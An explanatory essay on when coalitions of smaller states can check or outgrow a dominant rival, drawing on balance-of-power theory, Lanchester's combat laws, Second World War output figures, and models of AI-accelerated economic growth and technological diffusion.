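# When coalitions of smaller actors can check or overtake a dominant rival

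## What a coalition against a dominant rival is, and what counts as success

Weaker states have often joined forces against a stronger one, with different results. Napoleon's France nearly dominated Europe in 1810, but by 1815 a coalition of the other great powers had defeated it. In ancient China, six states tried several times to combine against the rising state of Qin, but by 221 BC Qin had conquered all six and founded an empire.

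*Toward a Dynamic Theory of International Politics* (Hui 2004) compares China and Europe because most theories of international relations grew out of European history, where would-be conquerors kept failing. A scholar who started from China would expect conquest to succeed and would have to explain why Europe stayed divided. Hui concludes that neither outcome was certain beforehand. Artificial intelligence now raises the same question of what decides between these outcomes, because a leading state or company might pull so far ahead that the others could not stop it even by working together.

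### The basic terms

A coalition consists of two or more independent actors that coordinate against a common rival while keeping their own interests. The members need not like each other. *Grand strategy* (McCallion, 2024) lists alliances that joined Catholics with Protestants, monarchies with republics, and capitalists with communists while they faced a common danger. Such alliances seldom outlast the danger. *Structural Realism after the Cold War* (Waltz, 2000) notes that the last four grand coalitions (two against Napoleon and one in each world war) all collapsed once they had won.

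A dominant rival is stronger than any single opponent but not necessarily stronger than all of them together, so a coalition may succeed against it. If the other actors in its system can no longer effectively constrain it even together, the rival has become a hegemon. Many writers use the word more loosely, for whichever state leads. Hui, for instance, calls the Chinese state of Wei hegemonic in the fourth century BC, although a neighbour soon inflicted decisive defeats on it.

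Balancing means opposing the strongest or most threatening actor. McCallion divides it into internal balancing, in which a state builds up its own forces and wealth, and external balancing, in which it forms alliances and tries to divide its adversaries. The United States and the Soviet Union relied mainly on internal balancing during the Cold War because there was no third great power whose allegiance could change the balance between them. *Of the Balance of Power*, by the eighteenth-century philosopher David Hume, gives an ancient example of external balancing. Hiero, king of Syracuse, was an ally of Rome but sent help to its enemy Carthage, because he thought that if Carthage fell, nobody could resist the Romans and his own kingdom would depend on their goodwill.

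Other states bandwagon or pass the buck. Bandwagoning means siding with the stronger or more threatening actor, for safety or for a share of the gains. Buck-passing means leaving others to oppose it. Hume thought that Britain's zeal against France had encouraged buck-passing among its allies, who "always reckon upon our force as upon their own" and so turned down reasonable peace terms. Hui also lists neutrality, appeasement and submission as alternatives. All of these choices help the rival, even neutrality, which may look harmless to the state that declares it.

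### Winning a battle, checking the rival, outgrowing it

When people say that a coalition succeeded, they may mean that it won an engagement, such as a battle or campaign. They may mean that it checked the rival for good, so that deterrence, pressure or defeat stopped the rival from dominating and the rival never recovered enough to try again. Or they may mean that it outgrew the rival, so that its members' combined resources came to exceed the rival's.

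A coalition can win a battle and still fail to check its rival. In 247 BC an alliance of Chinese states defeated Qin and pushed its army back to the Yellow River. Qin then used bribes to get the allied commander dismissed, the alliance dissolved, and within 26 years Qin had conquered all six rival states.

A check can also wear off, and even a complete success against one rival can make it easier for another to dominate. In Hui's account of the centuries before Qin's rise, other states stopped several would-be conquerors. An alliance checked the southern state of Chu in 656 BC, but another power had to check it again in 632 BC. The alliance that crushed the state of Qi in 284 BC had a more lasting effect, since Qi lost its rank as a great power and withdrew into isolation. But Qi had been Qin's strongest competitor. Its defeat left Qin as the main threat to the remaining states, most of which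 were by then too weak to do much about it.

More fighting does not always bring more security. Hume wrote that the peace Britain accepted at Ryswick in 1697 had been on offer since 1692, and he blamed more than half of Britain's wars with France on British vehemence. If he was right, the coalition against Louis XIV fought for five more years without improving its terms.

Fiammenghi (2011), in *The Security Curve and the Structure of International Politics*, judges whether a coalition has checked its rival by the rival's security, meaning its probability of survival. By this measure, France was safest around 1740, when it was not overwhelmingly strong. In 1807 it was the strongest power but in growing danger. Counting the coalition's members is a poor method. Many states sided with Napoleon, out of fear or in hope of territory, and Austria fought him almost alone in 1809. Fiammenghi argues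 that this tally matters little, because Denmark or Saxony could hardly affect France's security, while Austria, Britain and Russia could.

A smaller power can sometimes check a larger rival without coming near it in size, most clearly with nuclear weapons. Waltz wrote in 2000 that China had only five to seven missiles able to hit almost any American target, plus a dozen or more that could reach the west coast. He doubted that the United States would risk losing Seattle or San Francisco by trying to destroy them all on the ground. Greater size also doesn't guarantee that a power can check its rival. Waltz wrote that the European Union had the population, resources, technology and military capabilities of a great power but lacked the organisation and common will to use them. A coalition's combined resources are therefore the most it can use against a rival, and it may use far less.

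### Hume, Waltz and Walt

Hume wrote his essay to settle whether the balance of power was a modern invention, and he found the practice throughout ancient Greece. Athens supported Thebes against Sparta until Thebes won at Leuctra, then immediately switched to Sparta's side. Every leading Greek state faced a confederacy against it, often one that included its former friends, even when it behaved moderately.

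Rome was the great exception, because its neighbours let it subdue them one after another. Philip of Macedon stayed neutral while Rome and Carthage fought over what Hume took to be universal empire, and then allied with the Carthaginian general Hannibal on unwise terms. Masinissa, a North African king, helped Rome against Carthage, when a simple treaty with Carthage would have kept the Romans out of Africa. Hume held that balancing rests on common sense and obvious reasoning, but he admitted that the rulers of his own day practised it little better than the ancients had. His essay is therefore better read as advice to statesmen than as a general law of how they behave.

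Waltz made the bolder claim that "overwhelming power repels and leads others to try to balance against it", because states have no authority above them and each must look after its own survival. The strong state's intentions make little difference, he argued, because weaker states cannot be sure how it will behave later. He cited the reactions to Charles V, Louis XIV, Napoleon, Wilhelm II and Hitler. He also argued that dominance tends not to last because dominant powers wear themselves out by taking on too many tasks abroad.

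Waltz acknowledged a weakness in the theory, which is that it predicts a balance will return but not when. This is a serious gap for anyone judging a particular coalition, because a balance that returns after the members have lost their independence does not help them. All five of his examples are also European, and Hui's comparison with China calls into question this reliance on European cases. Later researchers have tested his prediction on larger sets of cases.

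In *The origins of alliances*, Stephen Walt amended the theory after studying how Middle Eastern states chose their allies between 1955 and 1979. He argued that states form alliances to balance threats, not simply power, and that how threatening a state is depends on its overall strength, its proximity, its offensive capability and the intentions others see in it. A strong state far away may provoke less opposition than a weaker one next door. McCallion gives the current example of NATO, whose eastern European members fear Russia more than its western European members do and are keener to take drastic measures against it. Even Waltz came close to this point when he explained why European governments accepted American leadership but would not accept that of another European state.

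Hui is not sure that the amendment adds much. If powerful states generally expand whenever they get the chance, power is itself the threat, and the two theories lead to the same conclusion. They differ mainly where a strong state has persuaded others that it means no harm.

### Decisive strategic advantage

Opposing a strong state makes sense only while it has some chance of working. Fiammenghi describes the relation between power and security as a curve. While a state is weak, more power makes it safer, because it can attract allies and deter enemies. Past a certain point, further gains drive allies away and lead neutral states to join its enemies, so its security falls. If it keeps growing, it may reach what he calls the absolute security threshold, beyond which no group of states can impede it and the rest have to bandwagon. He names the Macedonians and the Romans as powers that reached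 this threshold.

The threshold is easier to define than to identify in practice. Hui estimates that the six Chinese states together no longer matched Qin after 257 BC, but the allies defeated Qin ten years later. She warns against assuming that such calculations determine the outcome.

Writers on AI use the related idea of a "decisive strategic advantage", the philosopher Nick Bostrom's 2014 term for a lead in technology and other areas large enough to allow complete world domination. The EA Forum entry *Decisive strategic advantage* notes that this advantage is relative to the opposition, so technology sufficient to conquer the world in the year 1000 might not be enough today. It adds that the power to destroy may fall well short of such an advantage, because domination may require safety from every present and future attack.

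Technological leads have tended to fade. Followers copy what the leader had to discover, which is how Japan and China grew faster than the United States for long stretches of the twentieth century. AI revived the question of whether a lead can last, because a lead in AI might help the leader extend it. In *The Free World Must Prevail*, a chapter of Situational Awareness, Leopold Aschenbrenner thought it plausible that growth would reach tens of percent a year and that the leaders' economies would be far larger than the others within a decade.

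Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025) argues that once AI can do both mental and physical work, a country can turn its output into more labour, which produces more output, and so on. Growth would then be superexponential, meaning that the percentage growth rate itself keeps rising. An economy that starts ahead would grow faster than a smaller one, and the gap would widen every year.

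The same arithmetic can favour a coalition. The United States has roughly 25% of world output, so if all other countries traded freely with each other, their bloc would start with 75% and could outgrow it. This assumes that every country gets the new AI at the same time. A country that got it early might pass half of world output before the others had organised. The leading side might also be a bloc. Forethought thinks the most likely route to lasting economic dominance is for the United States and its allies to extend their export controls on AI chips to hold back authoritarian countries.

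Whether a leading country can outgrow the rest of the world depends largely on how quickly others can copy its technology. Forethought tentatively concludes that the leader could do so only if it made a concerted effort to stop its technology from spreading. A commenter on the forum LessWrong, replying to *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world*, disagreed, arguing that spying, leaks and imitation happen at human speed and so would not become a hundred times faster just because the leader's progress did.

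Sytsma (2026), in *Decisive Economic Advantage*, a report for the research organisation RAND, looked for the dividing line by simulating competition between two blocs thousands of times, varying how fast techniques spread, how quickly investment responds and how far hardware limits the use of AI. The follower caught up in some runs, but in others a modest early lead compounded into extreme dominance. This could happen even without AI that speeds up its own improvement, because wide use of AI generated experience, as well as profits that paid for further use. The model assumes that AI works reliably and can replace human labour completely, so its results are better evidence of which forces matter than of how likely either outcome is.

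### Seven questions to ask of a coalition

An observer can begin to answer the first two of these questions from published figures, before any coalition exists. The others require judgement about how the members and the rival will behave.

1. Is the combined strength enough? A dominant rival beats each member alone, so everything turns on whether the members together can match it.
2. Who is growing faster? A coalition that is too weak today may be strong enough in ten years, and one that is strong enough today may not stay so.
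3. Who will join? Potential members may balance, bandwagon or pass the buck, and the choices of the strongest count for most.
4. How will the members share the gains and the effort? Each would like the rival stopped at someone else's expense.
5. Can the rival split the members? Bribes, threats and separate deals cost less than a war against all of them.
6. Can they act as one? Resources that no common authority can direct may never reach the place where the coalition needs them.
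7. Is there time? In Sytsma's simulations a follower gained far more by acting while the economic gap was small than by trying to stop the leader later, and where AI was already accelerating its own progress, late efforts generally failed.

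## Comparing strength: whether members who would lose one by one can win together

Harrison (1998), in *The economics of World War II*, compared the two sides as they stood in 1938. The alliance led by Britain and France, including their empires, produced about 40% more than Germany, Italy, Japan and their colonies. Britain and France alone produced about 30% less than the three Axis powers. Whether the coalition had enough combined strength therefore depended on how much of the empires' output it could use.

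### What to count

A state's GDP sets an upper limit on what it could devote to a long contest. The size of its armed forces is a better guide to what it could do immediately. In a contest over AI, compute (the processing capacity used to train and run AI systems) may matter more than either.

A country with a large population and output can still have a weak economy. In 1938 China had three times the population of the Japanese empire and 1.4 times its output, yet its economy disintegrated under Japanese attack. Harrison argues that poor countries are prone to this because, once their factories switch to making weapons, the factories have little left to sell to farmers, and food stops reaching the towns.

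Some resources also can't be used elsewhere. During the war Germany took 30 to 40% of the national product of France, the Netherlands and Norway, but far less from the poorer farming regions of eastern Europe, which it had counted on to make it self-sufficient. Adding up a coalition's resources can likewise overstate its strength, because a member's soldiers add little if they must stay to guard its own border, and its factories add little if nobody can ship what they make.

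Difficulty coordinating can also weaken a larger group. *Coordination costs may counteract the positive effects of a larger group size* (2026) reviews studies of fights between animal groups and finds that the larger group usually wins. Vervet monkeys are an exception. Their larger groups spread out more widely, and the more dispersed groups won fewer encounters. In the paper's mathematical model, coordination costs can cancel the whole advantage of numbers. Monkeys are only an analogy for states, but allies spread over several fronts face a similar difficulty.

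### Lanchester's linear and square laws

Even with the right totals, much depends on whether the members can all act against the rival at once. The British engineer Frederick Lanchester worked out why early in the First World War, and his *Aircraft in Warfare* (1916) contrasted ancient combat with modern.

With swords, a soldier usually faces one opponent at a time, and extra soldiers wait behind the line until someone in front falls. If both sides fight equally well, they lose equal numbers, and each side's strength is proportional to its size, a relationship called the linear law. The law also describes artillery fire into an area where the enemy is known to be, because a larger force has more guns but also gives the enemy's shells more to hit.

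With rifles or naval guns, every unit on the larger side can fire at the same time. Suppose a coalition has C units, each destroying c rival units per hour, and the rival has R units, each destroying r coalition units per hour. Then R falls at the rate cC, and C falls at the rate rR. MacKay (2005), in *Lanchester combat models*, divides one rate by the other and finds that cC² − rR² stays the same throughout the battle. If it starts positive, the coalition wins, because only the rival's numbers can then reach zero. Each side's strength is therefore its effectiveness per unit times the square of its numbers, a result known as the square law.

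Suppose a rival has 40 units and five coalition members have 12 each, with all units equally effective and all fighting to the end. Each member would lose if it fought the rival alone. Under the square law, the united coalition wins with about 45 units left (the square root of 3,600 − 1,600). If the rival can fight the members one at a time, the rival wins with about 30 units left (the square root of 1,600 − 5 × 144), and it loses fewer than two units in beating the first member. Under the linear law, the two sides lose units one for one, so the coalition wins with 20 units left whether its members fight together or one at a time.

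Partial unity gives results in between:

| How the rival meets the five members | Square law | Linear law |
|---|---|---|
| All five together | Coalition wins, about 45 left | Coalition wins, 20 left |
| Three together, then the other two together | Coalition wins, about 16 left | Coalition wins, 20 left |
| Three together, then the other two singly | Rival wins, 4 left | Coalition wins, 20 left |
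| One at a time | Rival wins, about 30 left | Coalition wins, 20 left |

A united coalition can also match its rival with less effective units. Under the square law, its 60 units break even with the rival's 40 if each is 44% as effective as a rival unit (1,600 ÷ 3,600). Under the linear law, each must be 67% as effective (40 ÷ 60). If the members fight one at a time under the square law, each of their units must be 2.2 times as effective as a rival unit to break even (1,600 ÷ 720).

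Weak members can still help a coalition win. MacKay finds that the strength of a mixed force equals its total number of units squared, multiplied by their average effectiveness. Thirty units would lose to a rival's 40 equally effective ones. If 30 more units join them, each only a quarter as effective, the combined force wins, partly because the newcomers draw fire away from the better units.

Lanchester found the same logic in Napoleon's Italian campaign, where Napoleon beat two Austrian armies near Verona before they could join. Lanchester also calculated how much Britain would weaken its battle fleet by dividing it. If an enemy could attack two equal halves separately, the halves would need about 40% more ships in total to match the strength of a single fleet. The same calculation applies to two equal allies who cannot reach each other.

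### Which contests follow which law

Lanchester thought the naval battles of his day came closest to the square law, since gunners aimed at individual ships and a whole fleet could concentrate its fire from miles away. On land he expected more exceptions, such as a small force that has dug in. *Modeling Warfare in Social Animals* similarly distinguishes fights among animals that consist of separate duels, in which spare members of the larger group wait their turn, from fights in which the larger group gangs up on isolated opponents.

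Lanchester also expected air combat to follow the square law, because aircraft can attack from every direction. Horwood, MacKay and Price (2014), in *Concentration and Asymmetry in Air Combat*, tested this against data from several air campaigns. They found that air combat does not follow the law, and that attackers and defenders gained differently from numbers.

A rival with much better technology can reduce the benefit of numbers. MacKay analyses a battle in which a few highly effective units face a crowd of weaker ones that cannot all use their weapons at once. The smaller side may then win at least the early stages of a battle it would lose under the square law.

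The records of land battles support neither law well. *Fitting Lanchester Equations to the Battles of Kursk and Ardennes* (Lucas and Turkes, 2004) used daily data from two large battles of the Second World War. None of the basic laws fitted particularly well, and none did consistently better than the others. The Dupuy Institute's *Lanchester equations have been weighed* (2016) counts nine tests on data sets the institute developed, and none of the tests could establish either law.

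*Putting the art before the force* (Pincombe, Pincombe and Pearce, 2010) found that at Kursk, the huge tank battle of 1943, the best predictor of a side's losses was its own numbers, not the enemy's. On most days of the battle, the amount of small-arms ammunition the Germans fired was unrelated to how many German soldiers were fighting, although the usual equations assume that more soldiers fire more shots.

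MacKay does not find the poor fit surprising, because the square law describes one continuous battle in which everybody takes part, while good records are more likely to come from a series of small engagements. This explanation is consistent with the mathematics, but it does not make the law a reliable forecast. For an observer who does not know which law applies, the stricter figure of 67% is safer, because a coalition that passes only the square-law test relies on an advantage that these battle records do not confirm.

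Economic contests involve no attrition of this kind, but it still matters whether the rival can deal with the members separately or faces them all at once, as in a joint embargo.

### Essential members and the 50% threshold

*The Balance of Power* (Ordeshook, Niou and Rose, 1989) examines which states a winning coalition needs, without modeling battles. In its basic model, each state holds some amount of a single resource, and a coalition wins if it holds more than half of the total. A state is essential if at least one winning coalition would stop winning without it. Essential states survive because others may need them. Other states can safely divide up an inessential state's resources, because no coalition needs its help to win.

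Suppose four states hold 40, 30, 25 and 5 units. Any two of the three larger states have a majority, so each of the three is essential, meaning it can turn some losing combination into a winning one. The state with 25 is therefore as useful to a partner as the state with 40. The state with 5 is in danger because it cannot turn any losing combination into a winning one.

With a rival of 40 and five members of 12 each, all six are essential, but the rival needs only one partner to pass half, since 40 and 12 make 52, while the members must all join together. Four members could still outweigh the rival by 48 to 40 if the fifth stayed neutral, but not if the fifth joined the rival.

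A state with more than half of all resources wins alone, and the rest cannot overturn its position even if they all unite. At exactly half, neither side can defeat the other. The model has a surprising consequence here: a threatened state may save itself by giving resources to the largest state, to bring it up to exactly half. The others cannot win without that state, and none of them wants to help it grow further, because they would then be at its mercy. (Half of world output is also a dividing line when growth accelerates, for a different reason.)

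The threshold is this exact only because of the model's assumptions. *Conflict and Stability in Anarchic International Systems* (Niou and Ordeshook, 1990) treats resources as infinitely divisible, and as both what states want and what wins conflicts. The basic model also assumes that the larger side always wins, that fighting costs nothing and that allies combine their resources without loss. If a coalition could instead use only two-thirds of its members' resources, a rival with 40% of the total would match it, the same break-even point as under the linear law. Ordeshook and colleagues extend the model to cover growth, preventive war, the costs of war and geography.

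A majority coalition may never form, even when one is possible. *A Theory of the Balance of Power in International Systems* (Niou and Ordeshook, 1986), the original version of the theory, had to assume that leaders temper their wish for more resources with concern for their countries' survival. The 1990 version assumes no outside power to enforce agreements, and its main result is only that a balance of power protects every state in at least one abstract world. *The Theory of Games and the Balance of Power* (Wagner, 1986) builds a rival model and finds that systems of two to five states can be stable even when one state's gain is always another's loss. These results show that weaker states can protect themselves by forming coalitions, but not how often they will.

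### Allied and Axis output, 1938 to 1945

Harrison's annual figures let us try simple addition on the Second World War. The output ratios in the table compare the great powers on each side as of 1942, so they count the United States and the Soviet Union as Allies in every year, although neither was fighting alongside Britain before 1941. The troop ratios count only powers that were at war.

| Year | Output, Allies to Axis | Output, Soviet Union to Germany | Troops, eastern front | Troops, western and Pacific fronts |
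|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1938 | 2.4 | 1.0 | – | – |
| 1939 | 2.3 | 1.0 | – | 1.2 |
| 1940 | 2.1 | 1.1 | – | 0.8 |
| 1941 | 2.0 | 0.9 | 1.1 | 0.9 |
| 1942 | 2.1 | 0.7 | 1.4 | 1.1 |
| 1943 | 2.3 | 0.7 | 1.5 | 1.9 |
| 1944 | 3.1 | 0.8 | 1.9 | 1.9 |
| 1945 | 5.0 | 1.1 | 2.3 | 1.6 |

Counting all their eventual members, the Allies had at least twice the output of the Axis throughout the war, yet they were losing until sometime in 1942. Much of the reason is that the largest members had not yet joined. In early 1941 Britain, with an output that year of $344 billion at 1990 prices, faced Germany, Austria, Italy and occupied France, whose combined output was $715 billion. These figures exclude the British Empire. When Germany attacked the Soviet Union in June, the coalition's output rose to $703 billion. Only American entry in December gave it a two-to-one lead, even with Japan now on the other side.

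Countries that had joined also needed time to turn output into weapons, and the western Allies had put off mobilising until war looked inevitable. In 1940 Germany devoted 40% of its national income to the military, while the United States devoted 2%, a share that rose to 42% by 1943. Multiplying each power's output by its military share gives a rough comparison of effort. With the coalitions as they stood in 1942, the Allied lead by this measure was only 1.1 to 1 in 1940 and 1.3 in 1941, then 2.0 in 1942 and 2.4 in 1943. This measure matches the course of the war much better than output does.

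In Harrison's assessment, German and Japanese forces were also better than most of their opponents, so the western Allies needed a large margin in numbers, which they eventually had. Between 1942 and 1944 the Allies together built 2.6 times as many combat aircraft as the Axis and 4.7 times as many tanks.

Comparing output alone would have wrongly favored Germany on the eastern front. The Soviet economy was only about 70% the size of Germany's in 1942 and 1943, but the Soviet Union put more troops into the field and, by Harrison's estimate, built about three times as many tanks as Germany had available for that front. It devoted 61% of its output to the war in both years. The United States also shared equipment and advanced technology with Britain and the Soviet Union, while the Soviet Union did much of the fighting. The Axis powers never shared resources effectively, and each relied on its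 own isolated empire.

Harrison concludes that economics ultimately decided the outcome. But he attributes the end of the early Axis advance largely to military failures, not economic weakness. If Germany and Japan had won quickly, as they planned, the coalition could have lost despite having twice its rival's output, most of which it had not yet turned into weapons.

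## Comparing growth: when smaller, faster-growing actors overtake a larger one

A coalition too weak to stop its rival today may become strong enough if its members grow faster than the rival. Forming a coalition shortens the wait, because the members together start closer to the rival's size than any of them would alone.

### Overtaking at a steady rate

Suppose a leader of size L grows at rate g, and a smaller side of size S grows at a faster rate f. If both rates hold steady, the smaller side draws level after

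ln(L/S) ÷ (f − g)

years, where ln is the natural logarithm. Take a leader of 100 growing at 3% a year and four coalition members of 15 each growing at 7%. Together the members start at 60 and pass the leader in about 13 years. One member alone would need about 47 years.

The time a coalition needs to overtake its rival depends on the logarithm of their initial size ratio, so starting size matters less than one might expect. If the coalition grows four percentage points a year faster, each doubling of its starting size saves about 17 years, but halving the growth advantage doubles the wait. The most important thing to assess is therefore whether the members can keep growing faster than the rival.

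Past growth is a poor guide to whether a smaller, faster-growing country will overtake a larger one. Pritchett and Summers (2014), in *Asiaphoria Meets Regression to the Mean*, compared growth in output per head from decade to decade in up to 142 countries since 1950. Countries that grew unusually fast in one decade usually slowed towards the average in the next, keeping only about 30% of their lead in growth rate. After a gap of two decades, past growth had almost no predictive value.

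If the coalition follows this pattern, a four-point advantage over the last decade predicts an advantage of only about 1.2 points over the next. The last row of the table assumes a slower fade, in which the advantage starts at four points and halves every ten years.

| Members' growth advantage | Four members together | One member alone |
|---|---|---|
| Stays at 4 points | 13 years | 47 years |
| Stays at 1.2 points | 43 years | 158 years |
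| Starts at 4 points, halves every ten years | 31 years | Never |

In the last row, a lone member levels off at about 27% of the leader's size, but the four together still overtake the leader. Combining can therefore determine both whether and when the members overtake it.

Forecasters have often ignored this tendency to slow down. In his 1961 economics textbook, Paul Samuelson gave the Soviet Union a substantial chance of overtaking the American economy by the 1980s, and until the end of the 1980s many people expected Japan to keep outcompeting the world. Pritchett and Summers blame such errors on treating a growth rate as a permanent trait of a country. They also found that fast growth in developing countries tends to end in a sudden drop. A coalition of several fast growers can withstand a slump in one country better than a lone challenger can, unless the same shock hits all its members.

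### Why catch-up growth slows

A country far behind the technological frontier can copy the leader's methods, and because it has few machines and roads, each new machine or road adds a lot to output. Both advantages shrink as the country gets richer, and it has to make more of its own discoveries.

Fernández-Villaverde, Ohanian and Yao (2026) find in *The Neoclassical Growth of China* that China's output per head rose more than tenfold relative to the American level between 1978 and 2023, along much the same path as the earlier East Asian booms. In a VoxEU column, they forecast that China's output per head would level off at about 41% of the American figure around 2050. In an earlier version of the paper, Fernández-Villaverde and colleagues expected China to slow so much that the United States would probably grow faster.

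A coalition can overtake a rival in total output even if its people remain poorer. A state with four times the leader's population and 41% of its output per head would produce about 1.6 times as much. But a poor country's output can be hard to use in a long contest, as China's collapse under Japanese attack showed.

### When growth itself speeds up

So far each side's percentage growth rate has stayed constant or fallen. Under superexponential growth it rises, and Forethought illustrates this with the formula

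Y(t) = Y₀ ÷ (1 − kY₀t)

where Y₀ is starting output, t is time and k measures how strongly size feeds back into growth. At any moment the growth rate equals k times current output, so an economy that doubles in size also doubles its growth rate. After a time of 1/(kY₀) the bottom of the fraction reaches zero and output becomes infinite, a point that mathematicians call a singularity. An economy that starts out growing at 5% a year would reach it in 20 years.

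If two sides have the same k, the larger one grows faster from the start and its lead widens. Suppose a coalition that trades as one unit has 75 and its rival has 25. The table shows how both grow as the coalition approaches its singularity.

| Share of the coalition's time to singularity | Coalition | Rival | Rival's share of the total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 75 | 25 | 25% |
| 50% | 150 | 30 | 17% |
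| 90% | 750 | 36 | 4.5% |
| 99% | 7,500 | 37 | 0.5% |

The rival never shrinks. It grows by nearly half, but its share almost disappears because the coalition grows so much more.

Suppose the coalition consists of three separate economies of 25 that do not trade with each other. Each grows as fast as the rival, so each of the four keeps a quarter of the total. The three have to combine early, because only a combined economy grows faster. Under steady growth, they could wait and add up their output when they needed it. If the rival drew one of the three into its own bloc, each side would have 50 and they would grow at the same rate.

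A smaller side can still win if it has a higher k, perhaps because it invests more of its output or uses AI better. Suppose a coalition of size 40 is growing at 30% a year and a leader of size 60 at 20%. After two years both have reached 100. By then the coalition is growing at 75% a year and the leader at 33%, so the coalition moves ahead. At steady rates of 30% and 20%, the coalition would have needed about four years to catch up.

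With this formula, the side with the higher growth rate today reaches its singularity first, whatever its size. Equal growth rates would keep the shares at 40 and 60. To gain share, the coalition needs a k more than 1.5 times the leader's, because it is smaller. It also needs to remain one economy. If it split into four units of 10 with the same k, each would start out growing at only 7.5% a year, and the leader would outgrow them all.

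### How far to trust the formula

No economy can become infinite, so the formula must eventually fail. World population is the longest record of growth that followed a similar formula, and of how such growth ends.

*Population Growth and Technological Change* (Kremer, 1993) explains why size might raise growth. More people means more potential inventors, and an invention costs the same to make however many people use it. If technology also limits how many people the land can feed, then population's growth rate is proportional to its size, which gives the same formula with population in place of output. This pattern held for most of history but broke in the twentieth century, when families had fewer children as incomes rose.

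To test the idea, Kremer looked at regions that had lost contact with each other. Around 10,000 BC, melting ice flooded the land bridges between the Old World, the Americas, Australia and Tasmania. By 1500 the Old World, the largest region, had the most advanced technology and about 4.9 people per square kilometre. The Americas came next with 0.36, and then Australia with 0.026. Tasmania was about as thinly populated as Australia, but its people lacked even the boomerang and the spear-thrower. The four regions rank in technology exactly as they rank in area. Kremer puts the chance of this ranking at one in 24 if size made no difference. The match is suggestive, but four regions are a small sample, and they also differed in land quality.

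The larger regions pulled ahead only because the regions were isolated from one another. Kremer notes that bigger countries need not progress faster than small ones if techniques can spread between them, even with a very long delay. Belgium was richer than the more populous Zaire because its skills and institutions let it use what others had invented.

In 1960 the scientist Heinz von Foerster and colleagues fitted the formula to world population and found that it would become infinite on Friday, 13 November 2026. Time reported that von Foerster did not take the prediction literally. The date has passed, and population had been falling below the formula's curve since about 2000. Yakovenko (2025), in *The End of Hyperbolic Growth in Human Population and CO2 Emissions*, finds that the formula fits population well from 1700 to 2000 and expects population to peak around 2030 at about 8.2 billion.

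Yakovenko also finds that the formula's k roughly quadrupled around 1700, and attributes the change to the Industrial Revolution and fossil fuels. If one country went through a similar change before the others, it could overturn any forecast based on today's sizes and growth rates. Johansen and Sornette, in *Finite-time singularity in the dynamics of the world population*, treat an approaching singularity as a sign that the present kind of growth is about to give way to another. The formula is therefore most useful for judging which side is currently pulling ahead. How far ahead that side ends up depends on when growth reaches its limits.

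### Davidson's argument and the objections to it

Tom Davidson, who wrote Forethought's essay, uses the formula to ask whether one country could produce almost everything without attacking anyone. If a leader is 50% larger than a follower and both grow at 3% a year, the follower is about 14 years behind. If growth speeds up along the same path for both, the follower stays 14 years behind. But once output doubles every two years, 14 years is seven doublings, so the leader is 128 times as large as the follower. Davidson notes that most economists do not expect AI to speed up growth this much, and he considers four objections that would apply even if it did.

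Countries trade, so the rest of the world could grow as one bloc, and a leader would need more than half of world output to outgrow it. Davidson thinks AI could raise the United States' share above half. Britain's share of world output rose eightfold between 1500 and 1900, and a similar rise in America's output relative to everyone else's would give it 72%. The same calculation gives China two-thirds. The comparison is loose, since Britain's rise took four centuries and brought it to only 8%. Davidson doubts that the United States could get more than half through bargaining, because if the other countries formed a bloc without it, its share would shrink towards zero.

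The United States and its allies could together produce more than half of world output. Davidson puts the United States at about 25%, the European Union at 15%, Japan at 4%, Britain at 3%, Canada at 2% and Australia at 1.5%. These rounded figures add up to 50.5%, so the bloc would lose its majority if any member left, even Australia. Any of the six could therefore bargain for better terms by threatening to leave.

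A second objection is that no country makes everything it needs. Advanced chips, for example, depend on machines from the Dutch company ASML, and a leader that cut itself off would have to rediscover much of what ASML knows. Davidson replies that a break in trade might cut output everywhere to a third of its previous level, so a leader that had more than half of the total would still be ahead. The leader could also withdraw gradually. If output were doubling every year or faster, it would soon make up the loss, and it might get a favourable deal just by threatening to withdraw.

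This reply assumes that the break hurts both sides equally. Suppose instead that the leader's output falls by two thirds, from 60 to 20, while the others' combined output falls by half, from 40 to 20. The leader then no longer has a majority. A coalition that controls suppliers the leader cannot quickly replace is therefore stronger than its share of output suggests, if those suppliers stay loyal.

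Davidson finds the third objection, technological diffusion, the most convincing. Techniques spread from the leader to followers through trade, copying, hiring or theft. When OpenAI announced its reasoning model o1, a published graph of how performance rose with computing time made similar systems much easier to build. Customers who pay to use a model can train their own models on its answers, and buyers can take apart a robot or phone to see how it works. A government could try to block this spread, but its companies would want to keep selling. Each company profits from its sales abroad and is harmed little by the resulting loss of the national lead, so without restrictions companies would sell more than a country seeking dominance would want.

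Trade may also move production abroad. AI can supply thinking, but most of the world's factories and workers are outside the United States. Davidson imagines American AI systems teaching German workers to build robots in German factories, where those robots would then build the next generation. To stop this, the US government would have to give up large revenues and perhaps lose customers to Chinese AI companies. Davidson thinks a small group that had seized power in a coup might still try, because it could want dominance more than national income, and that a bloc united against authoritarian states might try too.

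The fourth objection is that after a coalition wins, a majority of its members can outgrow the rest. Imagine 100 people with equal shares of output. Any 51 of them can form a bloc and outgrow the other 49, but then 26 of the 51 can do the same to the remaining 25, and so on. Members who foresee this may prefer that nobody outgrow anybody.

Davidson is not persuaded that this would stop them. Members might accept the risk, as people who stage coups do, or use new technology to make binding promises. He gives more weight to two other answers. A shared ideology such as democracy might hold the bloc together, and a single country has a government to stop part of it from breaking away. A coalition of independent states has no such government, so the fear of being dropped later is a greater obstacle for a coalition than for a single-country rival.

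Even a country that outgrew the others might not stay ahead, because they would catch up once it reached the limits of what technology can do. Davidson suggests that it could make its lead permanent by claiming resources in space first, since less than a billionth of the sun's energy reaches the Earth. A country with 90% of world output that took 90% of the solar system's resources would keep that share after growth ended. It is less clear whether a country with 60% could take nearly everything, because the others would have good reason to resist while they still could. Davidson thinks it conceivable but unlikely that even a single company could outgrow the world.

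Nuclear weapons, like China's missiles, can offset a difference in size. Sam Winter-Levy of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace pointed out to Davidson that the American economy is about 15 times the size of Russia's and 1,000 times the size of North Korea's, yet the United States cannot dominate either country. A coalition with a secure nuclear deterrent may therefore keep its independence after falling behind economically, unless its rival eventually develops technology that defeats the deterrent.

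### Whether copying can keep up

How much diffusion helps the followers depends on how long copying takes compared with how fast the leader grows. If followers reproduce everything the leader does after a fixed delay, the leader's output per unit of the followers' resources exceeds theirs by a factor of 2 raised to the power of the delay divided by the doubling time. For followers with the same resources as the leader, the lead is:

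| Leader's output doubles every | Followers two years behind | Followers six months behind |
|---|---|---|
| 23 years (3% growth) | 1.06 times | 1.02 times |
| 2 years | 2 times | 1.2 times |
| 1 year | 4 times | 1.4 times |
| 3 months | 256 times | 4 times |

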